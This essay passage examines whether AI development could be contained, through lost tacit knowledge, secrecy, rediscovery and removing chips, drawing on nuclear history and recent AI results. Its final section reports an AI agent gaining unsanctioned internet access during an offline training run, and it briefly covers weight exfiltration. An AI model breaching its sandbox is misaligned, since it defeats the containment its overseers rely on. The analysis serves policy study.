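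Starting in the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to make up for a lack of skill by buying machines. It had plenty of money, and it acquired furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and weapons-related computer programs, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq onto a harder route to bomb material, but the programme's most general weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

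MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore conclude only that lost skill would slow any attempt to rearm and give inspectors more time to detect it. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) builds on this idea and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament last.

### Copying a laser, a measurement and a secret material

Secrecy could explain some of the difficulties of bomb programmes, but Harry Collins, another sociologist, found the same pattern in open science. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser. Nobody managed it from written sources alone. Every scientist who succeeded had learned from somebody with a working laser, and advice from a middleman who had never built one was not enough.

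Collins later studied a case in which replication took much longer. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations in a sapphire crystal die away, and they reported values that Western laboratories could not reproduce for about twenty years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and partly to mistrust. A *Nature* editorial, *A little knowledge* (2014), called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

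These cases show that papers are a poor substitute for a colleague who has done the work before, but not what happens when no such colleague exists. A laboratory that could visit a working laser had little reason to keep trying alone. The Soviet bomb team had to work alone, and it succeeded in four years.

Fogbank is closer to a true loss. It is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, and the factory that made it closed after the last warheads of the 1980s were built. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, decided to make it again for the W76, a submarine missile warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood it had left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing. The agency was confident because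 it had made Fogbank before, even though its own review of an earlier project had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an account from Los Alamos of why remaking the material failed at first. The new team reconstructed the process from historical records, built a modern plant and produced a material purer than the original. It didn't work properly because the warhead depended on an impurity in the old material whose importance nobody had recognised. Interviewing the original workers would not have helped, since they did not know this either. The team had to discover it, and recertified the process in 2008.

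The first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million for fixing Fogbank production, $23 million for developing a substitute and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant ready. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe and blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch. Disarmament groups agreed with NNSA on this point, for their own reasons. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* objects that advocates of a new warhead had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for one, when the problem only needed more attention.

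Management did make things worse. The new plant opened a year late, which halved the time set aside for relearning the process. But even on the gloomiest reading, Fogbank gives little reason to hope that a technology will disappear. The agency lost its factory and most of its experts, yet it had the material again eight years after deciding to restart production. The overrun was small for a programme that the agency had estimated would cost between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion. The agency was also developing a substitute, so even a permanent loss might not have stopped work on the warhead.

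### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's firearms are a popular example of a society giving up an invention. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths quickly learned to copy them, and within a few decades armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought a long peace and licensed gunmaking, and demand and production both fell.

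But the Japanese never forgot how to make guns. Licensed smiths went on making some, schools went on teaching gunnery, and farmers used guns to keep wild animals off their crops. Gun designs stopped improving, though, and when Western warships arrived in the 1850s, many Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned long before. The country then rearmed within a few decades. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that nuclear weapons, too, can be abandoned without being forgotten.

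Fogbank production had stopped completely for about a decade, while Japanese gunmaking continued on a small scale for more than two centuries. A little continuous practice seems to preserve a skill much better than an archive does. This matters for AI because most proposals to restrain it would allow plenty of smaller-scale work to continue.

### What could fade in AI

AI development is far more fully written down than bomb-making ever was. A machinist needs a lot of skill to turn a drawing into a metal part, whereas a training run is a computer program that reads its settings directly from a file. Someone with the code, the settings, the data and suitable chips can repeat the run with little of the original team's experience. The code, settings and data for OLMo-2, the open model in Patel and Han's experiments, are all public.

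| Know-how | Written or craft | What would make it fade |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and public code | Written, with copies all over the world | Little short of social collapse |
| A company's private code and configuration files | Written, with few copies | Deletion; new chips or software that cannot run them |
| Logs of past training runs | Written, but hard to interpret | Deletion; departure of the people who understand them |
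| Data mixtures | The proportions are written; choosing good ones is craft | No new models to choose them for |
| Debugging large runs | Mostly craft | No large runs |
| Judging which small-scale results will hold at large scale | Mostly craft | No large runs to check the guesses |

A data mixture is the proportions of web pages, computer code, books and other text in the training data. The proportions for one model can be written down on a page, but choosing them for the next model is harder because the best mixture changes with the model's size and the available sources.

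Debugging a training run is harder to reduce to written instructions. Thousands of chips can work together for weeks before the loss suddenly jumps. The cause might be a faulty chip, a batch of strange text or settings that have become unstable. The engineers have to decide whether to wait, skip some data or go back to an earlier saved copy, and a wrong guess can waste days of computing on an expensive cluster. Engineers write some of this down. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of the engineers who trained its OPT-175B model, including the crashes and restarts. A newcomer can learn a good deal from it about what the engineers tried, but less about how they guessed what was wrong.

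If gw's account of OpenAI is right, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It had the published papers, its own private files, large amounts of hardware and many of the people who had trained GPT-4. That would mean even all of these don't guarantee a successful frontier run, although part of what OpenAI lacked may have been a discovery it hadn't yet made rather than a skill.

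The ability to judge what will scale would probably fade first. Researchers try ideas in small runs and predict which will still help in a large one. This is especially hard for innovations whose benefit depends on scale, since a method that looks useless in a small run may be valuable in a large one. Researchers learn whether they were right by doing large runs. Under a strict cap on compute, they could go on publishing, predicting and training small models for years without being able to check their predictions at scale.

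The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Older designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi remembered relying more on their computer models during that time and coming to trust them more, especially as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. AI researchers under a cap might also grow more confident as their judgment got worse, and would find out only when the first large run after the cap went wrong.

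Three years is not long enough to lose much else. Most of the engineers would still be working with computers, many of them on models just below the cap, and they could relearn the rest in a few training runs. The loss would be greater if a government closed the large clusters and also ended smaller training work, because the teams would disperse into other jobs. After ten years, much of their code would no longer run on the available machines, but most of the people would still be young enough to hire. After thirty years, most of the experienced people would have retired, and the gap would be close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's two generations. These are guesses based on nuclear weapons and Fogbank, and AI could easily be quicker to relearn, because a researcher can run a small experiment overnight, which bomb designers never could.

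Lost skill can be measured as a drop in compute efficiency, *A*. Suppose a dispersed team has lost know-how that used to cut its compute needs by two-thirds. Its *A* falls to a third of its earlier value, so inspectors can safely miss three times as much hidden computing. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the loss sets the team back by about one year. The setback lasts only until the team relearns the methods, perhaps with help from an old model that can explain them.

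The claim that a technology "cannot be uninvented" is very nearly true of published methods. No plausible halt to AI development would erase the Transformer, for example, because it takes only a few pages to describe, students build small ones as an exercise, and anyone with a single chip can check whether theirs works.

An unpublished recipe is easier to lose. If a company deleted its files and its staff scattered, the exact settings would be lost immediately. The staff would remember the main choices for years and could recover most of the others by experiment. The hardest details to recover would be those they didn't know mattered, such as a quirk of an old text filter that happened to improve the model. This would be the AI equivalent of the Fogbank impurity, and a new team might take a long time to notice that anything was missing.

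The skill of running a frontier training effort can also fade, but for that to happen, a government would have to stop nearly all training in every country with experienced teams for decades. Even then, the next generation would start with the papers and the knowledge that large models work, which the people who trained GPT-2 in 2019 did not have. They and their competitors took about seven years to get from GPT-2 to the models of 2026, and they spent much of that time finding out things that are now public.

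## Secrecy, leaks and independent rediscovery

A method that only one company knows is the easiest to lose, so it is the best candidate for containment. If the company kept it secret, or a government ordered it deleted, everyone else would have to do without it. Bostrom replies, in the second half of step 2, that somebody would rediscover it. Somebody might also get it from the company before then.

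### How methods get out

Most AI methods have spread because their inventors published them, as Google's researchers did with the Transformer. The leading companies now publish much less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Both companies have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Engineers who leave may not take files or reveal trade secrets, but they may keep using their general skills. If an engineer steers a new employer away from a bad approach, a court can't easily tell whether the advice came from a confidential experiment or from good judgment.

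Hackers can steal ideas too. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from an employee forum, The New York Times reported the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Model weights are easier to guard than training methods, partly because the files are so large. A thief who could send out only one megabit a second would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte model, and the company might notice the traffic. (Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting outgoing traffic for this reason.) A two-page description of a training method takes up about ten kilobytes, so it could be sent in a tenth of a second, and an employee could also simply remember it. Access to weights is also easier to restrict, because most employees can do their jobs without touching the files, while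 researchers have to know a method to improve it.

Rivals can learn a good deal without contact with the company's staff or computers. A product shows them that a capability is possible, and its price and speed give hints about how it works. They can also distil the product's answers into their own model, but that gives them some of the capability without the method, so they may still need another model to copy in order to build the next one.

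### Multiple discovery

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1973 how people could send each other encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept his method secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found the same method in 1977 and published it, so the secrecy kept it from the rest of the world for only four years. The method became known as RSA, after the three researchers' initials.

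Sociologists call independent rediscovery "multiple discovery". In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the knowledge it builds on exists and enough able people are working. Robert Merton, who had studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, went further in 1961. He thought multiple discovery was the normal case, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because publication stopped everyone else from looking.

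A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's numbers with a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples have no man reaching for them, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. Merton's list was close to this, with 179 discoveries that had two discoverers and 51 that had three. If discovery works like this, 58 percent of discoveries have a single discoverer, and many possible discoveries go unmade.

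Merton could reply that publishing a discovery prevents rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened. He may be right, but records of published science can't show whether he is, and secret cases like GCHQ's are rare. His data also show that rediscovery can be slow, with at least ten years between the discoveries in about a third of the cases.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

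In October 2026, AI systems at two companies made the same discovery about 3-SAT within days or weeks of each other. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a group of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm avoids this kind of growth and that solving 3-SAT with *n* switches always takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

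On October 26, OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in its running time is *n* multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Anthropic then released its own refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic had tried to keep its algorithm secret, it would have been alone in having one for ten days at most.

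It happened again in November with VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two companies published proofs about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Anthropic published first, but OpenAI dates its result to November 6, more than two weeks before publication, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI kept a discovery of great interest to its rivals from the public during that time, but still lost its lead.

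Outside researchers were also quick. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler refutation of ETH, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends O'Donnell's as the place to start for understanding the proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary version in 18 pages. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively. These researchers already knew that ETH was false and could read how the companies had refuted it, so their work is evidence of how fast a published idea spreads, but not of how long they would have needed on their own.

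The two matching discoveries are stronger evidence of rediscovery, but they come from many more attempts. Earlier in October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. But its models had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems given to them, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If a second company's models also had a 10 percent chance on each problem, they would not soon rediscover most of what the first company had found. The real chance is probably higher, because a problem that suits one model is likely to suit another.

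The companies may also have had a common source of inspiration. OpenAI's release included a much faster method of multiplying matrices. Anthropic's algorithm dates from ten days later, and the paper describing it cites research on tensors, which mathematicians use to study matrix multiplication. The release could have suggested a useful approach to Anthropic's model, though this is a guess.

AI training methods should be slower to rediscover than the ETH result, for two reasons. ETH was a famous question, so everyone knew where to look, but nobody has posed most of the questions that new training methods answer. A computer can also check a proof, while a researcher may need an expensive training run to find out whether a training method works. The ETH case is also a poor guide to how companies treat valuable secrets, because neither company gave up a commercial advantage by publishing. Szeider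 calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches or rules, far more than any computer could store.

### Reasoning models and the lag of open models

OpenAI had a commercial reason to guard the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with both more training and more time to think, but it did not publish the details of the training method. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

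The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to o1, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1's release. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and published a paper explaining the method. It had given an existing model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded the model for correct answers. In one version, the model learned to reason at length from these rewards alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar approach the same week.

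DeepSeek also reported that it had tried searching through a tree of possible reasoning steps, which many outsiders suspected was OpenAI's secret method, and had failed to make it work. This suggests that DeepSeek had to find a working method itself. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might contain some of those outputs. Copying could have improved R1's answers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result because o1's full reasoning was hidden. OpenAI may have helped DeepSeek most by showing that reinforcement learning worked.

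Counting from o1's release, however, leaves out much of the time the secret was kept. Reuters reported in November 2023, 14 months before R1, that OpenAI was working on a project called Q*, which other reports later linked to o1.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones have the same problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on a combined benchmark scale. A year earlier, using different methods, it had estimated about a year. The later figure is now more than a year old, and both compare capabilities, so neither directly measures how long a method takes to spread. An open developer can match a closed model by distillation or with a different method. It can also fall behind because it lacks chips, even if it knows every method the leader uses. Still, a government that relied on one company's secrecy to keep a *capability* scarce should expect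 to gain months, unless something else holds the followers back.

### How long a secret lasts

A secret is useful until it leaks or somebody rediscovers it. Cocks's method didn't leak for at least 24 years, but somebody rediscovered it after four, so the secret was useful for four years and better security would not have extended that.

Nobody knows these times in advance. Suppose that a leak would take *L* months on average, that rediscovery would take *R* months, and that each is equally likely to happen at any moment, independently of the other. The secret's expected life is then

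*L* × *R* / (*L* + *R*)

which is always shorter than either average, because either event can end the secret.

In an invented example, 100 employees know a training method, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it, so the average time to a leak is 12 months. Four rivals are working on the same problem. Each would need 48 months on average to solve it alone, so the average time until the first of them solves it is also 12 months. The table shows what happens if the company tells fewer people or if the rivals' research becomes four times as fast.

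| People who know | Rivals' speed | Average time to leak | Average time to rediscovery | Expected life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | 12 months | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| 20 | Normal | 60 months | 12 months | 10.0 months |
| 100 | Four times as fast | 12 months | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| 20 | Four times as fast | 60 months | 3 months | 2.9 months |

Telling fewer people adds four months if rivals are slow, but only about two weeks if they are fast. High staff turnover, determined spies and a product that reveals too much all shorten the time to a leak, and a company can do something about each. It has much less control over how many rivals it has, how cheaply they can experiment or how good their AI systems are.

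AI may already have shortened what counts as a long wait for a better result. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch jokes that 35 days without an improvement would have persuaded him that OpenAI's matrix result was the best possible. OpenAI proved that it was, at least for one standard way of counting the steps. AI models that do research could also make leaks rarer, because a company using them needs to tell fewer people. The last row of the table shows that this helps little if the company's rivals have such models too.

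The formula measures only the time until a second organisation has the method. A spy agency that steals it will probably also keep it secret, and a rival company may do the same. Several organisations can therefore know a method for years before the public does, and each may believe it is the only one.

### Secret ideas in law

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and factory tours. The government obtained a court order against publication. About six months later, while the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from an amateur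 researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* ran the article.

No higher court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. A court order could silence Morland but not everyone else able to do what he had done, and the publicity had encouraged others to try.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US patent office forbid inventors from disclosing any kind of technology if a government agency thinks publication would harm national security. Several thousand of these orders are in force. But the office mostly learns of inventions from patent applications, and a company that keeps its training method as a trade secret doesn't file one. An order also can't stop a foreign competitor from finding the same method. Academic researchers have resisted these orders too. In 1978 the office issued one against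 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device, and withdrew it within months after protests.

China proposed a different approach in October 2026. Its draft would add 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that one stated aim is to prevent "improper proliferation". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The proposal came while China and the United States were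 making progress in talks on AI safety, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Xinhua. Its drafters evidently saw no point in restricting what foreigners can already download, as we would expect from step 2. The draft also leaves a gap in its coverage of private methods and models. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign developer could therefore still distil the model's answers unless the company prevented it.

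### What secrecy gains and what it costs

Delaying the spread of a discovery can be useful even if others are certain to rediscover it. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group found that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake slowed the German programme, but publishing Fermi's result could only have helped it. In AI, a secret method is easier to regulate when three companies know it than when thousands of people do. A few extra months could also give a government time to find hidden chips or agree on rules before a more efficient method reaches the chips' owners.

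Secrecy can itself reveal that research is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A secret AI programme could be just as conspicuous. Barnett points out that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing.

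The larger drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't examine what they don't know about. The ETH result is a mild example. Impagliazzo called the first version that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. He, Paturi and their colleague Ryan Williams prepared a clearer one before the release, without pay or confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as raw research data that outside experts can turn into understanding. A company that kept a new training method secret would give up this help, and independent researchers couldn't look for dangers that its staff had missed.

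Secrets can also concentrate power. If the gains multiply, ten methods that each make training 20 percent more efficient would give their owner a sixfold advantage in effective compute. Competitors with the same number of chips couldn't match its models, and voters and legislators might not know how far ahead it was.

Inspectors also need to know about secret methods, because the amount of hidden computing they can safely miss depends on the highest value of *A* that anyone has. If public methods give an *A* of 10 and a secret method gives 30, inspectors who know only the public methods will set their limit three times too high. A company could tell them in confidence, but this would slightly increase the risk of a leak. In the example above, adding 20 inspectors to the 100 employees who know the method would shorten the secret's expected life from six months to about five and a half.

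## What destroying or switching off hardware achieves

A government that cannot contain an idea can still destroy or switch off the hardware that uses it. Step 3 of the argument is that people can remove hardware, and step 4 is that better methods keep reducing how much hardware they need. Chips are easier to remove than discoveries, but inspectors have to find them first, and removing them works only until someone makes more.

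### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Chips are physical goods that companies buy and sell, so sales records give a rough count of them, but nobody could compile a similar inventory of training methods. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of AI chips from financial reports and analysts' figures, and converts the different chips into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its total in January 2026 was more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

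AI chips also use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting other data centre equipment. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the worldwide figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 need up to 70 megawatts, enough for nearly 60,000 American homes. The cluster's owner needs a large grid connection or a private power station, plus cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

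Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, when a site that Amazon had built for Anthropic became the largest. Developers build on this scale partly because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are close together.

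Very few companies supply the chips. Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of total computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. These companies design their chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. A government that could stop deliveries from either TSMC or ASML would stop most of the growth in supply.

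Destroying or switching off AI hardware would be easier if a government halted chip production early, because most of the stock is always new. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the computing power in existence at any time is less than a year old, and a government that halted production a year sooner would have less than a third as much hardware to find. Growth may now be somewhat slower. In late 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023.

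Chips also have short working lives, but waiting for them to wear out would not be enough to stop capabilities from growing. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue because newer models had replaced it, The Decoder reports, but the chips Nvidia had already sold still existed. Large cloud companies generally expect their servers to last five or six years. If a fifth of all chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, methods that tripled efficiency each year would still increase the effective compute of the remaining chips 2.4-fold a year (0.8 × 3).

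### Finding old chips and replacing lost ones

Inspectors would struggle most with chips bought before anyone was tracking them. Some buyers smuggle chips and leave no formal records. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and might refuse to let foreigners inspect military data centres. Even a state that had declared everything would have trouble convincing its rivals that it had.

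*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of the world's AI supercomputers and estimated, by comparison with chip production and sales, that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of their total capacity. Governments would find more than outside researchers because they can demand sales records and electricity bills. But even if they found 99 percent of a stock of 15 million H100 equivalents, the missing 150,000 could still carry out a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days if they were all in one place and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, a typical rate for large training runs. Chips spread across many small sites would be much harder to use together, so inspectors should worry more about how much of the missing hardware is in large clusters than about the total missing.

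New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them, and those factories also determine how quickly destroyed chips could be replaced. If total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, it doubles every seven months, so the next seven months of production equal everything produced before. At 2.5-fold, doubling takes nine months. An attacker who destroyed every AI chip in the world but left the factories running would therefore set the supply of chips back by less than a year. The data centres might take longer to replace than the chips. A large new one normally takes a year or more, although Elon Musk's xAI got 100,000 chips running in 122 days by moving into an existing factory.

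Replacing a chip factory is much slower. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it announced a delay because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Full production began near the end of 2024. TSMC had working factories to copy, suppliers who were still in business and staff who had done it before. Rebuilding would take far longer if the factories in Taiwan were gone and their staff had scattered.

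Chipmaking therefore depends on knowledge too, and on much more tacit knowledge than AI training does. Engineers spend months adjusting hundreds of production steps before most of the chips on a wafer work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about nuclear weapons applies here at least as well as it does to software. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature. So a long enough shutdown of the chip industry could cause engineers to lose skills, not just stop using them. It would also cut off the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals, since TSMC makes those too. Governments could avoid this by closing only the production lines for AI chips, but then the engineers on the other lines would preserve most of the skill.

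### Model weights

A model's weights are harder to remove than chips but easier to remove than published ideas. The developer can delete them but cannot prove to others that no copy is left. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and developers save more copies as backups during training. An inspector can watch a technician erase a disk but cannot tell whether the same weights are stored elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and expects it to remain one even if the developer kept tamper-proof records throughout training.

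Proving that no hidden chips exist is in principle similar to proving that no hidden copies of a model's weights exist. But a copy of the weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, while a cluster big enough to train a frontier model fills a building and uses as much power as a town, so inspectors can at least look for buildings and power lines.

For this reason Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of dangerous models. If a developer did train one, Barnett would have inspectors monitor the chips the developer uses to run models, possibly indefinitely. If the weights then got out, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, and a few chips might be enough to run it.

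In early 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them where anyone could download them. Meta sent legal notices asking websites to remove copies, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already saved. LLaMA was not dangerous, and Meta released its successor openly a few months later, but a company that released a dangerous model by mistake would have no better way to recover the copies.

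| What a government wants to remove | What it would have to do | How a rival could check | How it could come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centres | Switch off, seize or destroy them | Inspect the site and its power supply | Working factories replace the chips in months |
| Chips in unknown places | Find them | Compare sales records with inspections, which leaves some doubt | The owner is still using them |
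| Advanced chip factories | Close or destroy a small number of plants | Inspect the plants | Experienced engineers rebuild in years |
| Private weights | Make the developer delete every copy | No reliable method yet | The developer kept a copy or trains the model again |
| Released weights | Persuade or force everyone who has a copy to delete it | No method | Anyone with a copy shares it |
| Published methods | Make everyone forget them | No method | Anyone reads the papers |

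### How better methods make up for lost chips

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that compute efficiency, *A*, triples every year. After *t* years the requirement falls to

10^26 / 3^*t*

which is about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. A legal limit of 10^26 operations would by then allow training runs 27 times larger than the dangerous one. To keep up, the government would have to cut its limit by two-thirds every year.

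A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, 3,700 H100s could reach the same capability in a month three years later. If it grew sixfold a year, 460 would be enough. The original cluster would be among the larger data centres of 2024, while 460 H100s would fit in part of an ordinary one.

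The same growth makes up for lost hardware. If a government removes a share *f* of all chips and efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, effective compute returns to its old level after

*t* = log(1 / (1 − *f*)) / log *g*

years. If it removes 90 percent, efficiency has to rise tenfold, which takes 2.1 years at 3-fold a year and 1.3 years at 6-fold. The table also includes a rate of 1.3-fold, the low guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* for changes to the core learning method alone.

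| Share of chips removed | Years to make up the loss at 1.3-fold a year | At 3-fold | At 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 17.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Removing 99 percent of chips instead of 90 percent leaves a tenth as many, but adds only 2.1 years of delay if algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year. Each further tenfold cut adds another 2.1 years and is probably harder to achieve, because the chips that are easiest to find will already be gone. The delay also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 1.3-fold a year, removing 90 percent of chips would hold effective compute below its old level for most of a decade, long enough for governments to negotiate a treaty and build an inspectorate. At 6-fold a year, they would have little more than a year.

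These figures assume that research continues at its old rate, but researchers who had lost 90 percent of their chips could run far fewer experiments. Some of their discoveries might also help less in smaller training runs. For both reasons, the true times could be longer than the table shows.

Some other complications would make them shorter. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers and could move some of those to training. A developer that loses 90 percent of its chips can also still complete a one-month training run by running the remaining chips for ten months. Finally, the table counts from the day of the loss and assumes that nobody rebuilds.

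If people rebuild the hardware, they keep the efficiency gained in the meantime. Suppose that effective compute starts at 1 and the loss of 90 percent of chips reduces it to 0.1. After 2.1 years of research that triples efficiency each year, it is back to 1. When the owners then replace their chips, it jumps to 10, because they have as many chips as before and use them ten times as well. Hardware is reversible in a way that algorithmic progress is not, since the number of chips fell and recovered while *A* rose throughout.

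Removing the chips would still have gained the government a good deal of time. If everybody had kept their chips and gone on buying more, hardware would have grown about 12-fold in the same 2.1 years at Epoch AI's long-run rate, and effective compute would be about 120 instead of 10. But the government would face a harder problem at the end of that time, because any given capability would take a tenth of the hardware it did before.

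Similarly, a developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps the training methods can train another model like it. As methods improve, the replacement takes less compute every year.

### OpenAI's halt in autumn 2026

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that an AI agent had gained limited access to the internet during a training run that was supposed to be offline. It stopped that run and, within a week, had also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference [running a trained model] with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI planned to continue the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

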